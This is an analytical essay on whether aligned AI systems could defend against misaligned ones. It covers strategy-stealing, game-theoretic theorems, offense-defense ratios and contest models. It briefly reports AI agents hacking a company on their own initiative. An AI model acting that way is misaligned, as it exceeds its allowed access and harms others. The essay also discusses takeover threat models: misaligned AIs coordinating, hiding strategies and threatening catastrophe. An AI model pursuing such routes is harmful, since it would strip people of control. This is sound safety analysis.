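# How attack costs, first-mover advantage and detection determine how much aligned AI a defence needs

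## What the argument claims and how a margin is measured

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, and a capable enough one might do great damage or take control away from people altogether. One common reply to this worry concedes that some systems will be misaligned, but holds that many powerful AI systems will coexist and the aligned ones will find and stop the rest, roughly as a police force keeps crime in check without making every citizen honest. This reply is often called "balance of power". How good it is depends on how much stronger the aligned side has to be. That depends on whether attack takes fewer resources than defence, whether a surprise or a single invention can settle the outcome, and whether anyone notices the misaligned systems in time.

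Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Many AI systems of roughly similar ability exist, so no single one is far ahead of the others.
2. Enough of them are aligned.
3. The amount that counts as enough is an amount the world can actually reach.

People who argue that enough aligned AI can protect against misaligned AI rarely say how much is enough. If aligned systems win whenever they match the misaligned ones, half of all AI is enough and the argument is easy to accept. But if 1% of the world's AI can do irreparable damage, even having 98% of AI aligned would not be enough. Anyone who says that enough aligned AI is attainable is assuming a threshold somewhere between these cases.

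### What LeCun and Karnofsky said

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, once took a position at the very low end of how much aligned AI a defence needs. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a Facebook post in which he proposed responding to a malevolent general AI by building a specialised AI whose only purpose is to destroy it. LeCun wrote that the specialist would win, "assuming they both have access to the same computational resources", because it could devote all its resources to the fight while its opponent had to use some for taking over the world. He tagged the post as not really serious, so Muehlhauser didn't respond to the proposal. LeCun later repeated the claim in earnest in an online debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

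If the defender wins comfortably at equal resources, the factor it needs is one or less. Suppose each side has 100 units of computing power, a unit is equally useful to both, and the malevolent system uses 40 on its takeover. It has 60 left to protect itself, so a defender with about 60 units would match it.

This argument has two problems. First, the aligned machine in LeCun's duel attacks the malevolent system, but nobody is assigned to protect the people, power grids and computer networks that the malevolent system is attacking in the meantime. Second, the point about diverted resources also applies to the aligned side, probably with more force. Most aligned systems will be writing software or answering customers when trouble starts, and only some of them, the usable fraction, will be free and permitted to fight. If aligned systems outnumber misaligned ones nine to one but only a tenth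 of them can act, the effective ratio is 0.9 to one.

The law further reduces the usable fraction. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) points out that a defensive AI has to act within the law, while a hostile one can break into servers and spend stolen money. It adds that the defender may have the authorities, legitimate funds and public trust on its side. Boaz Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) calls for "a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute" to go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times. That would set a minimum for the usable fraction, but Barak does not say how high is sufficient.

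By 2024 LeCun was asking for a lead, which is a stronger requirement than parity. In a TIME interview that January, he said that society's "good guys" had to stay ahead by making faster progress. Then "it's my good AI against your bad AI", with smarter good systems taking down bad ones as police and armies do. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which no one would have if AI were openly released. LeCun answered that plenty of Americans own powerful weapons too. He did not specify how large the lead had to be.

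Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, makes a more cautious claim. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes how safe AI in wide use could make it harder for similarly powerful dangerous AI to do harm. Safe systems would already have found and patched many of the security holes, and a dangerous system would have more trouble earning money or winning allies against safe competitors. The added difficulty could be small or large, and Karnofsky does not claim that it would guarantee the defence succeeds.

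Karnofsky came closer to giving numbers in a July 2025 conversation with Rob Wiblin, published as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He raised the objection that even if the good side has 90% of resources, 1% might be enough to destroy the world. He thinks such situations have been very uncommon historically. In his view, bioweapons are an example only in theory, and nuclear weapons would threaten civilisation only in very large numbers. His default assumption is that a good side with 99%, 90% or 70% of the resources has a better than even chance of winning. Wiblin replied with cases where this default might fail: biology, a sudden leap by one developer, and competition that rewards recklessness. Karnofsky accepted that these could happen but didn't think we should expect them.

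The historical record is evidence, but it is limited because it covers human criminals and armies, who cannot copy themselves. It also could not contain a case in which a small minority ended civilisation, since nobody would be left to record it. Karnofsky cannot easily think of small-scale collapses of this kind either, which is better support because those would have left witnesses.

Some writers consider many competing AI systems without assuming that any are aligned. In *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, artificial superintelligences (ASIs) that care nothing for humans still avoid gathering too many resources, because becoming conspicuous would invite attack from the others. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers a superintelligence that humans cannot punish but that must compete with rivals for what humans produce. If rivalry alone protected people, the aligned share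 would hardly matter. Karnofsky doubts that rivalry would be enough. In the same interview, he said that if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons, humans would be in a great deal of trouble. Adding systems also adds chances for a bad one to appear. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that a single system with an incentive to seize power could destabilise a whole group, and concedes that strategies of playing AIs against each other are difficult to formalise.

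### Capacity, share and ratio

Aligned capacity, D, is everything the aligned side can put into a conflict, including computing power, running copies of AI systems and equipment. Misaligned capacity, A, is the equivalent for the misaligned side, measured in the same unit. The aligned share, s, is D/(D + A). The ratio D/A equals s/(1 − s), so the share and the ratio can each be calculated from the other.

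| Aligned units per misaligned unit (D/A) | Aligned share | Misaligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |

When nearly all AI is aligned, a small increase in the aligned share greatly increases the ratio of aligned to misaligned AI. Going from 50% to 51% aligned moves the ratio from 1 to 1.04, while going from 98% to 99% moves it from 49 to 99. The second step halves the misaligned share and barely changes the aligned share, so the ratio roughly doubles. Karnofsky's figures of 70%, 90% and 99% correspond to ratios of about 2.3, 9 and 99. The largest ratio is more than forty times the smallest and eleven times the middle one, so a defence that works at 99% may be hopeless at 90%.

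The required superiority factor, R, is the smallest ratio D/A at which the defence holds with a stated probability h, called the hold probability. The matching share is R/(1 + R). R means little unless h is given. Karnofsky's "more than 50/50" refers to an h a little above one half, and someone who would tolerate only a 1% chance of losing could accept every fact he cites and still ask for a much larger R. R also depends on the attack advantage, the number of units of defence needed to offset one unit of attack. The aligned capacity margin is the amount by which D actually exceeds A, and the argument succeeds where that margin is at least as large as R requires.

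All of this measures how much of the world's AI is on the aligned side, not how well aligned any one system is. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) derives a "required degree of alignment", but that is how much a single AI must care about humans before a mutually beneficial relationship is possible. Karnofsky distinguishes AI that is merely misaligned, as most people are with the greater good, from AI that is misaligned and seeking power. An AI that falls well short of perfect alignment, for example because it has some odd preferences, can still count towards D if it does its defensive work.

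### Why the number of systems can mislead

Most AI systems can be aligned without most AI capacity being aligned. Suppose ten companies each run one system, and only the tenth company's system is unaligned. If that company owns as much computing power as the other nine together, the ratio of aligned to unaligned capacity is one.

Copying makes the problem worse. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, also from 2022, estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Those copies would ordinarily count as one system, but they would equal something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population. In reply to the balance-of-power objection, the essay argues that giving many companies and governments access to AI does not help if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing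 to coordinate, because what matters is total numbers and resources. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* similarly argues that one trained AI would provide hundreds of thousands of tireless instances to do research, possibly all inside a single corporation, which could then pull ahead of everyone else. In that case the premise of similar ability also fails.

Copies of one system also share its flaws, so capacity is likely to become misaligned in large blocks. Suppose five developers each have 20% of the world's AI capacity, and either all of a developer's copies are aligned or none are. One failure leaves the aligned side with 80%, a ratio of 4. Two failures leave it with 60%, a ratio of 1.5. If R is 3, the world can survive one failure but not two. If R is 10, it cannot survive any, and even with twenty equal developers it could survive only one.

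### Three goals of defence

People who disagree about R sometimes have different goals for the defence in mind. The most demanding goal is to prevent any serious harm, so that a single successful attack counts as a failure. Karnofsky does not claim that a defence can achieve this, and he admits in his comparison with policing that bad things still happen. In July 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun blamed leaky test environments and called such incidents "totally preventable". He may be right, but the good behaviour of most other AI systems that month did not prevent this one. Judged by the goal of preventing any serious harm, the incident is a warning, but it shows very little about whether AI could take over the world.

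Preventing takeover is a more modest aim. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* defines defeat as a state in which everyone could be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. To achieve that, the misaligned side must overpower everyone else, so a modest ratio may be enough to stop it unless some small force can win outright. Barak's thesis that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence concerns this aim. His opening example is Kim Jong Un, whom he ranks among the most "misaligned" people who ever lived and who has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. Humanity has survived him so far, but North Korea commands a tiny part of the world's resources. The example is therefore evidence that humanity can survive at a very large ratio, but it is not evidence about a ratio of 3.

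The remaining goal is to keep most of the influence over the future with humans or aligned AI. A misaligned system could prevent this without attacking anyone, by earning money lawfully, buying computing power and growing. Success is a matter of degree, since each percentage point of capacity that the aligned side loses may cost it some influence. If influence were proportional to resources, as the strategy-stealing assumption implies, the aligned side would need more than half of all capacity to keep most of the influence, and a 9-to-1 ratio of aligned to misaligned capacity to keep 90% of it.

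## When share of resources would equal share of influence

The idea that influence is proportional to resources comes from a thought experiment. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, asked what happens if an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. (Christiano is an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center.) He suggested that humans might then hope for at least 99% of the universe's resources to go to things humans like. The argument runs as follows:

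1. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI.
2. Whatever strategy the AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, each group has an analogous strategy that gains about as much.
3. A hundred equal parties are now competing for a fixed total, so by symmetry each expects 1% of it.
4. The 99 human groups together expect 99%.

Step 2 is the strategy-stealing assumption. The influence has to be "flexible", meaning that humans can decide later how to use it, because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. Christiano finds the assumption most plausible for ordinary ways of gathering resources. If an unaligned AI gets rich by running a business, an aligned AI can run the same kind of business and pay the money into a different account. He finds it less plausible for something like a parliament with obscure rules, where a clever manoeuvre might serve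 only one set of values.

The name comes from the theory of two-player games such as Gomoku, in which players take turns placing stones and try to get five in a row. Suppose the second player had a guaranteed winning strategy. The first player could then make any opening move, pretend to be the second player, and use that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The argument works only if the game treats both players alike and an extra move never hurts. It fails in chess, where having to move can be a disadvantage, and in Go when White gets bonus points for moving second. The contest between humans and AI isn't a two-player, turn-based game, so Christiano's argument needs other support.

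### Taylor's theorems

That support comes from AI researcher Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a prize, and the shares always add up to 1. An unknown fact about the environment may affect which actions earn larger shares. The game is symmetric if a player's share depends on what the players do and not on who they are. A coalition is a set of players who plan together.

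The theorem that matters for Christiano concerns a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. If the coalition knows how the other players choose their actions, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact is.

For the proof, suppose 75 players face a coalition of 25. The 75 divide into three teams of 25, and each team independently picks its actions using the same probabilities as the opposing coalition. The game then has four interchangeable teams, so each expects a quarter of the prize and the majority expects three quarters. Taylor notes that this strategy requires no better coordination from the majority than from its opponents, since nobody has to coordinate with more than 24 others.

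When the numbers don't divide evenly, the guarantee is slightly worse than proportional. If 70 players face 30, the majority can form only two full teams of 30, with ten players left over, so it is guaranteed two thirds rather than 70%. The guarantee depends on the ratio D/A rounded down to a whole number, in this case from 2.33 to 2.

A game with five players shows that this loss can occur. Each player picks red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays a dollar, and those who picked the less popular one split the money. Two players work together, one picking red and the other blue. If the other three all pick the same colour, they lose three dollars between them. If they split two and one, they lose 50 cents between them, which is the best they can do. When the payoffs are rescaled so that the shares add up to 1, these three fifths of the players get half the prize, which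 is exactly what the theorem guarantees.

Taylor's other theorem shows that, for any number of players, there is a symmetric game in which any majority can take nearly everything. Suppose 100 players each name a number from 1 to 100, and those who name the most popular number split the prize. If a coalition of 51 secretly picks a number at random and every member names it, each outsider has a 1% chance of matching it, so the coalition expects at least 99% of the prize. The game is invented, and the coalition's advantage depends on the number staying secret. Taylor observes that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Still, the theorem means that no general strategy can guarantee a minority a worthwhile share in every symmetric game.

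Several of the assumptions are doubtful in practice. The majority has to know its opponents' strategy, but a misaligned AI may hide what it is doing. Even a visible strategy can be hard to copy, because the best way to gain resources depends on where a player is and what it already has. Taylor therefore treats an "action" as a general method for turning a player's circumstances into a plan, but admits that it isn't obvious how to infer that method from another agent's behaviour. In the model, all players also move at the same time and none can eliminate another, so first strikes cannot happen.

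The fixed size of the prize also matters. Suppose humans own 99 units of resources, an unaligned AI owns 1, and they compete for another 100. Each side can burn some of its own units, and its part of the new resources equals its fraction of everything burned. If the AI burns its one unit, humans can copy it by burning all 99 of theirs. They then win 99 of the new units and finish with 99, against 1 for the AI, which preserves their original share. If they burn only 9 units instead, they win 90 and finish with 180, against 10 for the AI. Humans who want as much as possible for themselves will therefore burn 9 and accept a ratio of 18 to 1, even though copying the AI would have kept it at 99 to 1.

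### What the eleven failures do to the required ratio

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. They affect the required superiority factor very differently.

Some of these multiply the minority's influence. The clearest example is the one Christiano calls "other preferences", which is that humans care about many things besides the long-run future. If the AI spends everything on gaining future influence and humans spend only a tenth of their resources on it, Christiano says the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence (exactly 1 part in 10.9, or 9.2%) instead of 1%. In general, if each unit of misaligned resources gains m times as much influence as an aligned unit, the aligned side needs m times the ratio of resources to keep the same share of influence. The table gives the ratio of aligned to misaligned resources needed for three levels of influence, with the aligned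 share in brackets.

| Influence to keep | No multiplier | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 (50%) | 2 (66.7%) | 10 (90.9%) |
| 90% | 9 (90%) | 18 (94.7%) | 90 (98.9%) |
| 99% | 99 (99%) | 198 (99.5%) | 990 (99.9%) |

A multiplier of ten makes the defence demanding but not hopeless. Christiano considers this advantage a one-off and thinks a majority might recover some of it, for example by taxing savers. The same arithmetic applies to a usable fraction below one.

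Coordination can also produce a multiplier, because AIs with simple, explicit goals might merge into one efficient coalition while humans fail to form 99 coalitions that work as well. Christiano points out that the gain from merging limits the damage. He also suggests ways for humans to pool resources without first agreeing how to use them, such as dividing the proceeds fairly or holding a lottery for control. A related worry is that effective institutions may be easier to build around goals that are easy to measure. He thinks this matters less than AI alignment, because a company spends most of its influence on wages and dividends for people.

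Persuasion and value drift work differently, because they move resources from one side to the other. Some ideologies may be easier to spread than others, and each generation may want something different from the last. As an illustration, suppose the aligned side starts with 99% of resources and loses 5% of its remaining holdings every year to people or systems with other goals. It falls below half in the fourteenth year, and would do so in the same year if it started with 99.9%. A larger initial share helps very little against steady losses, so the defence has to stop the losses. Christiano is relaxed about drift between human generations, partly because he is inclined to let his descendants decide for themselves. He is less relaxed about someone searching for an argument that could convince people of almost anything.

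Threats are harder to express as a ratio. Humans need food, air and freedom from plague, and an AI that only wants paperclips doesn't, so it can threaten to release a pathogen and humans cannot make the same threat back. The AI is still vulnerable in other ways, because it depends on power stations and chip factories. If an aligned AI defers to a particular person, an attacker may only need to manipulate that person. Christiano also describes a world in which 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. If the threat works, a ratio of 99 to 1 in resources becomes 1 to 1 in influence. Raising the ratio to 999 to 1 would not help if the smaller group could still carry out the threat, but taking away its means of destruction would.

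A critic on the forum LessWrong devised a game in which one player loses only because it is more cautious. The cautious player values winning at 3, the other player's victory at 2, and mutual destruction at 0. The reckless player values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. The cautious player moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both. After a pass, the reckless player has the same options, and if both pass, each wins with probability one half. The reckless player would press, since 60% of 3 is 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. The cautious player foresees this, so it values passing at 60% of 2, or 1.2, pressing at 1.8, and surrendering at 2. It therefore surrenders, even though it has the same options and moves first.

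The result depends on how bad defeat is. If the cautious player valued the other's victory below 1.8, it would do better to press the button than to surrender. The game is therefore a better model of a rivalry between two groups that could tolerate each other's victory than of a takeover that leaves humans with nothing.

Christiano treats recklessness more generally as a minor problem, arguing that it is much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. He may be right about accidents, but his argument isn't reassuring about the margin of aligned AI a defence needs, because if deliberate extinction is comparatively easy, the defence has to worry about a small misaligned group that wants it.

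The failure Christiano considers most important is a failure of alignment. If people can build smart AIs but cannot align them, then "build a really smart AI" is a good strategy for an agent whose goals match the ones such AIs happen to have, and agents with other goals can't copy it. Computing power in human hands doesn't count toward aligned capacity, the numerator of D/A, if every capable system that runs on it is misaligned. In a comment on the essay, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting each other would probably keep their 99%. He was less sure how the world would get into that position, because he usually worries about scenarios where alignment fails and unaligned AIs get most of the resources.

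The remaining item on the list is the possibility that civilisations like ours exist in simulations. Christiano sees no particular reason that would favour either side.

### Stopping a minority instead of copying it

A majority's ability to stop a minority from doing something bad lowers the requirement, whereas every correction so far has raised it or left it undefined. Christiano thinks that in practice a large coalition of humans can use this ability instead of copying the minority's strategy. For example, governments try to stop counterfeiters rather than printing a proportional amount of fake money. If aligned systems with 60% of resources (a ratio of 1.5 to misaligned systems) could find the misaligned ones and shut them down, they might keep nearly all the influence, rather than the 60% that proportionality would give them. Taylor's number-naming game is an extreme case, in which any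 majority takes almost everything.

But for this option to work, the majority also has to notice the misaligned systems, agree that they are a threat, and act before they can retaliate. Its members have to act as a single coalition, whereas the copying argument still holds if they split into separate groups. A majority that is slow or divided may have to fall back on copying. Suppression is also harder against an AI that grows through lawful business, because the majority has less reason to intervene than it would against plainly harmful conduct.

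### How wrong the critics think the assumption is

Christiano thinks strategy-stealing "isn't really true", but is close enough that people can reason as if it were and then examine the ways it fails. Others think it is a poor approximation. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) points out that one of Taylor's theorems concerns a very specific game and the other requires knowing the opponents' strategies, so neither gives much support to the general claim. It says that making the assumption true in practice would be close to impossible, but that the framework is still useful for thinking about competition.

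A commenter on that post went further and proposed changing Christiano's conclusion to say that the assumption is "more-or-less totally false". The commenter argued that unaligned AIs can start wars and pandemics that hurt humans far more than the AIs, that the human side will bicker and obey laws and taboos, and that safety measures may make aligned AIs less capable. Christiano had already listed most of these reasons. The two disagree about how large the effects are, and neither measures them. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, likewise expects good AIs to fail as defenders in many scenarios, because of imbalances between offence and defence, limited resources and people's reluctance to trust them.

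The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a different problem in the comments on Christiano's essay. An aligned AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and a common one is not adopting a subtle strategy because they don't understand it well enough. Such an AI would then lose to an unaligned one that doesn't need a user's approval. Christiano replied that users need not choose the strategy. They can ask for money and for continued control over it, and leave the method to the AI. That answers the objection if users can tell whether they are still in control, or if the AI judges this correctly for them. Christiano relies on the AI's judgment, since he concedes that a user may not be able to tell.

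Twenty-three readers of the essay estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%, and only four were above 50%. Byrnes gave 20%. The respondents were volunteers on one forum, so the poll shows that people who know the assumption well disagree about it, but not how far influence is from being proportional to resources.

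One critic, a commenter on Christiano's essay, wrote that a rogue AI, or a human group using a powerful AI to try to destroy humanity, would have a high chance of victory with even 0.25% of the world's resources. That is a ratio of 399 to 1 in favour of the defence. By this estimate, the required superiority factor must be above 399 just to give the defence an even chance.

The commenter supports this with a general claim that current technology heavily favours offence, and with a story in which the attacker hides until it can wipe out nearly everyone at once. Neither gives a reason to choose 0.25% over 0.01% or 5%, so the figure is best read as one person's guess. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, and 0.25% of that is over $250 billion, more than almost any country spends on its armed forces. No state with that much money has destroyed humanity, but this doesn't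 refute the estimate, because none is known to have tried.

Another reader replied that the assumption requires only that the other side have an equally good strategy, not that it copy the attacker move by move. This is correct, and it answers the complaint that a copier always reacts too late. But it doesn't show that the other side could defend itself, because a human group might have an equally effective way of killing everyone else, and using it would not protect anybody.

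### Expecting 99% and risking everything

Even if the assumption held perfectly, it would only describe averages. An aligned side has an expected share of 99% of the influence if it is certain to keep 99%, but also if it has a 99% chance of keeping everything and a 1% chance of losing everything. Taylor's theorem concerns expected shares, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases, even though humans give up some distant galaxies in the first and may all die in the second.

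If each side's share of influence is certain to equal its share of resources, a defender with 9 times the attacker's resources keeps 90% of the influence. If instead the winner takes everything, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of resources, the same defender has a 10% chance of losing everything. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 99 times the attacker's resources, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 999 times.

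The misaligned side may also be able to influence which case arises. An AI that cares only about its expected share would prefer a 2% chance of everything to a guaranteed 1%. If it takes that gamble, the humans' expected share falls only from 99% to 98%, but their chance of losing everything rises from zero to 2%.

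## How the relative cost of attack sets the required ratio

A defender with nine times the attacker's resources loses one time in ten if a unit of attack counts the same as a unit of defence, but the two are usually unequal. A few soldiers behind a wall can hold off many more, and one person who finds a flaw in widely used software can create work for thousands of companies. The offense-defense balance is the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending against that attack. The lower this relative cost, the larger the lead the aligned side needs.

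### A ratio of costs

The idea of comparing the costs of attack and defence comes from the study of war. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, credit the political scientist Robert Jervis with distinguishing two ways attack can be easier than defence. A dollar spent on attack may achieve more than a dollar spent on defence, or a side may gain by moving first. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later argued for treating the gain from moving first as a separate concept, and most analysts look only at costs. Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. In Sean Lynn-Jones's example, if a state must invest $3 million to defeat a state that has invested $1 million in defence, the balance is 3:1.

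In that notation, a larger number favours the defender. The attack advantage, k, is the number of units of defence needed to offset one unit of attack, so a larger k favours the attacker. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 corresponds to k = 1/3, while k = 3 means that the defender must spend three dollars for each of the attacker's. For wars of conquest, k has nearly always been below one. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, writes that conquering is almost never easier than defending, and uses "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest is easier than usual. People who worry about AI attacks often have in mind a k well above one, which would be strange for armies but less so for hacking or biological weapons.

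Who wins depends on the size of each side's forces as well as the balance. With k = 1/3, an attacker needs three times the defender's forces for an even chance of winning, so one with thirty times the defender's forces will probably win.

The relative cost of attack does not determine how often wars happen, and scholars have long disputed its effect. Van Evera argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, or when leaders wrongly believe that it is. James Fearon has argued that easy conquest should also make states more careful, since they risk total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few policymakers who reasoned that way. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, and finds that they are worst off when the advantage of attack is intermediate. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under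 the Security Dilemma*, finds that great powers almost always compete for security, and that offense-defense theory explains this less well than a structural theory of international politics does. These disputes matter for predicting attacks, but much less for the required superiority factor, R, which concerns the cost of stopping an attack that is assumed to happen.

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out two hidden assumptions in the older definitions. Lynn-Jones's version implies that the ratio is the same at every scale, so that if $3 million just offsets $1 million, $6 million must just offset $2 million. They argue that the balance often shifts as both sides spend more. Both versions also treat victory as certain once the attacker reaches the ratio. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore propose the ratio-for-success, which is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that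 gives the attacker a chosen level of expected success. If success means winning outright, and the chosen level is a probability of 1 − h, the ratio-for-success equals R.

### From costs to a required ratio

Getting from k to R takes a rule that turns each side's resources into a chance of winning. Economists call such a rule a contest success function, and they use it for lawsuits, lobbying and sport as well as war. The most common one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. In the version that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, sets out, the ratio of the two sides' chances equals the ratio of their efforts raised to some power. That power is the decisiveness, r. With D for aligned capacity and A for misaligned capacity, the chance that the defence holds is

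h = D^r / (D^r + (kA)^r)

The attacker's A units appear as kA because each of them takes k units of defence to offset. R follows in three steps:

1. Divide the defender's chance by the attacker's to get the odds: h/(1 − h) = (D/kA)^r.
2. Take the r-th root of both sides: D/kA = (h/(1 − h))^(1/r).
3. Multiply by k. The ratio D/A that gives a hold probability of h is R = k × (h/(1 − h))^(1/r).

Suppose k is 3, r is 1 and the misaligned side has 10 units. Those 10 units count as 30, so a defender with 30 units has an even chance and R is 3. To hold with 90% probability, the defender needs odds of 9 to 1, which takes 270 units, so R is 27. To hold with 99% probability, it needs odds of 99 to 1, which takes 2,970 units, so R is 297. The aligned shares in these three cases are 75%, 96.4% and 99.7%.

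These results depend heavily on r. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya's *Contest Functions* describes this exponent as a measure of noise. When r is close to zero, the contest is nearly a lottery and effort hardly matters, while at very high values the side with more effective effort almost always wins. The table gives R for several values of r, with k held at 3 and the aligned share in brackets.

| Decisiveness (r) | Hold with 50% | Hold with 90% | Hold with 99% |
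|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 (75%) | 243 (99.6%) | 29,403 (99.997%) |
| 1 | 3 (75%) | 27 (96.4%) | 297 (99.7%) |
| 2 | 3 (75%) | 9 (90%) | 29.8 (96.8%) |
| 3 | 3 (75%) | 6.2 (86.2%) | 13.9 (93.3%) |
| 10 | 3 (75%) | 3.7 (78.9%) | 4.7 (82.6%) |

### Why decisiveness matters as much as cost

For an even chance, only k matters, so some of the earlier claims imply limits on k. Karnofsky's default assumption, that a good side with 70% of the resources has a better than even chance, requires k to be below 2.33. LeCun's specialist machine, which beats a malevolent AI at equal resources, requires k to be below 1. The LessWrong commenter who gave a rogue AI a high chance of victory with 0.25% of the world's resources needs k to be above 399. The commenter therefore disagrees with the other two about the cost of attack by a factor of more than a hundred.

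For a defence that has to be reliable, r can matter more than k. In the 99% case with k = 3 and r = 1, R is 297. Reducing k to 1 would still leave R at 99, while raising r to 3 and keeping k at 3 would reduce R to 13.9. Reaching 13.9 by changing k alone would require a k of 0.14, so each unit of defence would have to offset about seven units of attack. Even Lynn-Jones's 3:1 in favour of the defender leaves R at 33 if r is 1 and the defence must hold with 99% probability.

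If k is 3 and r is 1, Karnofsky's three aligned shares of 70%, 90% and 99% hold 44%, 75% and 97% of the time, respectively. If r rises to 3, those figures become 32%, 96% and more than 99.99%. Raising r helps the aligned side at 90% and 99% but hurts it at 70%, because a higher r favours whichever side is ahead after adjusting for the cost of attack.

Jia and colleagues collect several derivations of the formula, which help explain what makes r high or low. One of them fits research races well. Firms compete for a patent by running trials, each trial produces an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea wins. If one firm runs 90 trials and its rival runs 10, each of the 100 trials is equally likely to produce the best idea, so the first firm wins 90% of the time, which matches the formula with r = 1. An AI conflict that depends on who comes up with the best new weapon or exploit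 would look similar, and the aligned side would need a very large lead to be safe.

A long struggle of many small engagements would have a higher r, because luck averages out. Suppose the aligned side has a 60% chance of winning each of 101 independent engagements, and whoever wins the most engagements wins overall. The aligned side would then win overall about 98% of the time. With r = 1, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to an effective lead of 1.5 to 1. For the same lead to give a 98% chance, r would have to be nearly 10. This assumes that no single engagement can be fatal. If the attacker only has to win once, having more engagements makes the defender's position worse.

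The ratio formula is also open to question. Hirshleifer's main purpose was to propose an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. He thinks the ratio form suits idealised conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The difference form suits conflicts with hiding places, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted, which sounds more like a fight against a misaligned AI hidden on the internet. The difference form also fits some military evidence better. Hirshleifer cites Trevor Dupuy's study of battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which extra strength made the most difference when the two sides were close to equal. In the ratio form, extra strength helps a side most while it is still behind.

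Under the difference form, R varies with the size of the attacking force. With k = 1 and a steepness of 0.04 per unit, a value from Hirshleifer's examples, the defender needs a lead of about 55 units for a 90% chance of holding, however many units the attacker has. That is a ratio of 1.55 against 100 attacking units and 6.5 against 10. But the same formula gives an attacker who commits nothing a 10% chance of beating a defender with 55 units. This makes sense if "success" is a share of the spoils, since a country that surrenders may keep something, but it makes little sense for a takeover, which can't happen unless someone attempts it.

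Under the ratio form, peace is never stable. If both sides commit nothing and split the prize, either can go from a 50% chance to certain victory by committing the smallest possible amount. Hirshleifer considers this a crucial flaw. It is less of a problem for calculating R, which assumes somebody has already decided to attack, so the ratio form is a reasonable default for takeover attempts. The accuracy of its results still depends on the guesses for k and r.

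### Lanchester's laws

One way to estimate k is from how effective individual units are. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester did this for military combat in a 1916 book, using equations that describe how two forces wear each other down. The results depend on whether units can combine their fire.

Suppose each attacking unit is nine times as effective as a defending unit. Under Lanchester's linear law, which describes combat as a series of one-on-one duels, each attacker removes nine defenders on average before a defender removes it. It therefore takes 900 defenders to cancel out 100 attackers, so k is 9.

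Now suppose every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Each attacker disables 0.09 defenders an hour and each defender disables 0.01 attackers an hour. If 300 defenders face 100 attackers, the attackers disable nine defenders in the first hour and the defenders disable three attackers. Each side has lost 3% of its units, so the ratio is still 3 to 1, and it stays there as the fight goes on. The defenders need only three times as many units as the attackers, so k is 3.

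Under the square law, if each of A attackers disables x defenders an hour and each of D defenders disables y attackers an hour, yD² − xA² stays constant as the fight reduces A and D. The two sides are evenly matched when it is zero, which happens when D/A is the square root of x/y. Here x/y is 9, so the defence needs three defenders per attacker to be evenly matched. The numbers are squared because each extra defender adds to its own side's fire and also gives the enemy another target to get through.

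The two laws can predict different winners for the same forces. If 400 defenders face 100 of these attackers, the attackers win with about 56 units left under the linear law, but the defenders win with about 265 left under the square law.

Hirshleifer notes that chance plays no part in Lanchester's equations. The side that is stronger after adjusting for effectiveness always wins, as the ratio form predicts when r approaches infinity. R then equals k for any hold probability. Someone who thinks luck matters can take k from Lanchester and choose a finite r.

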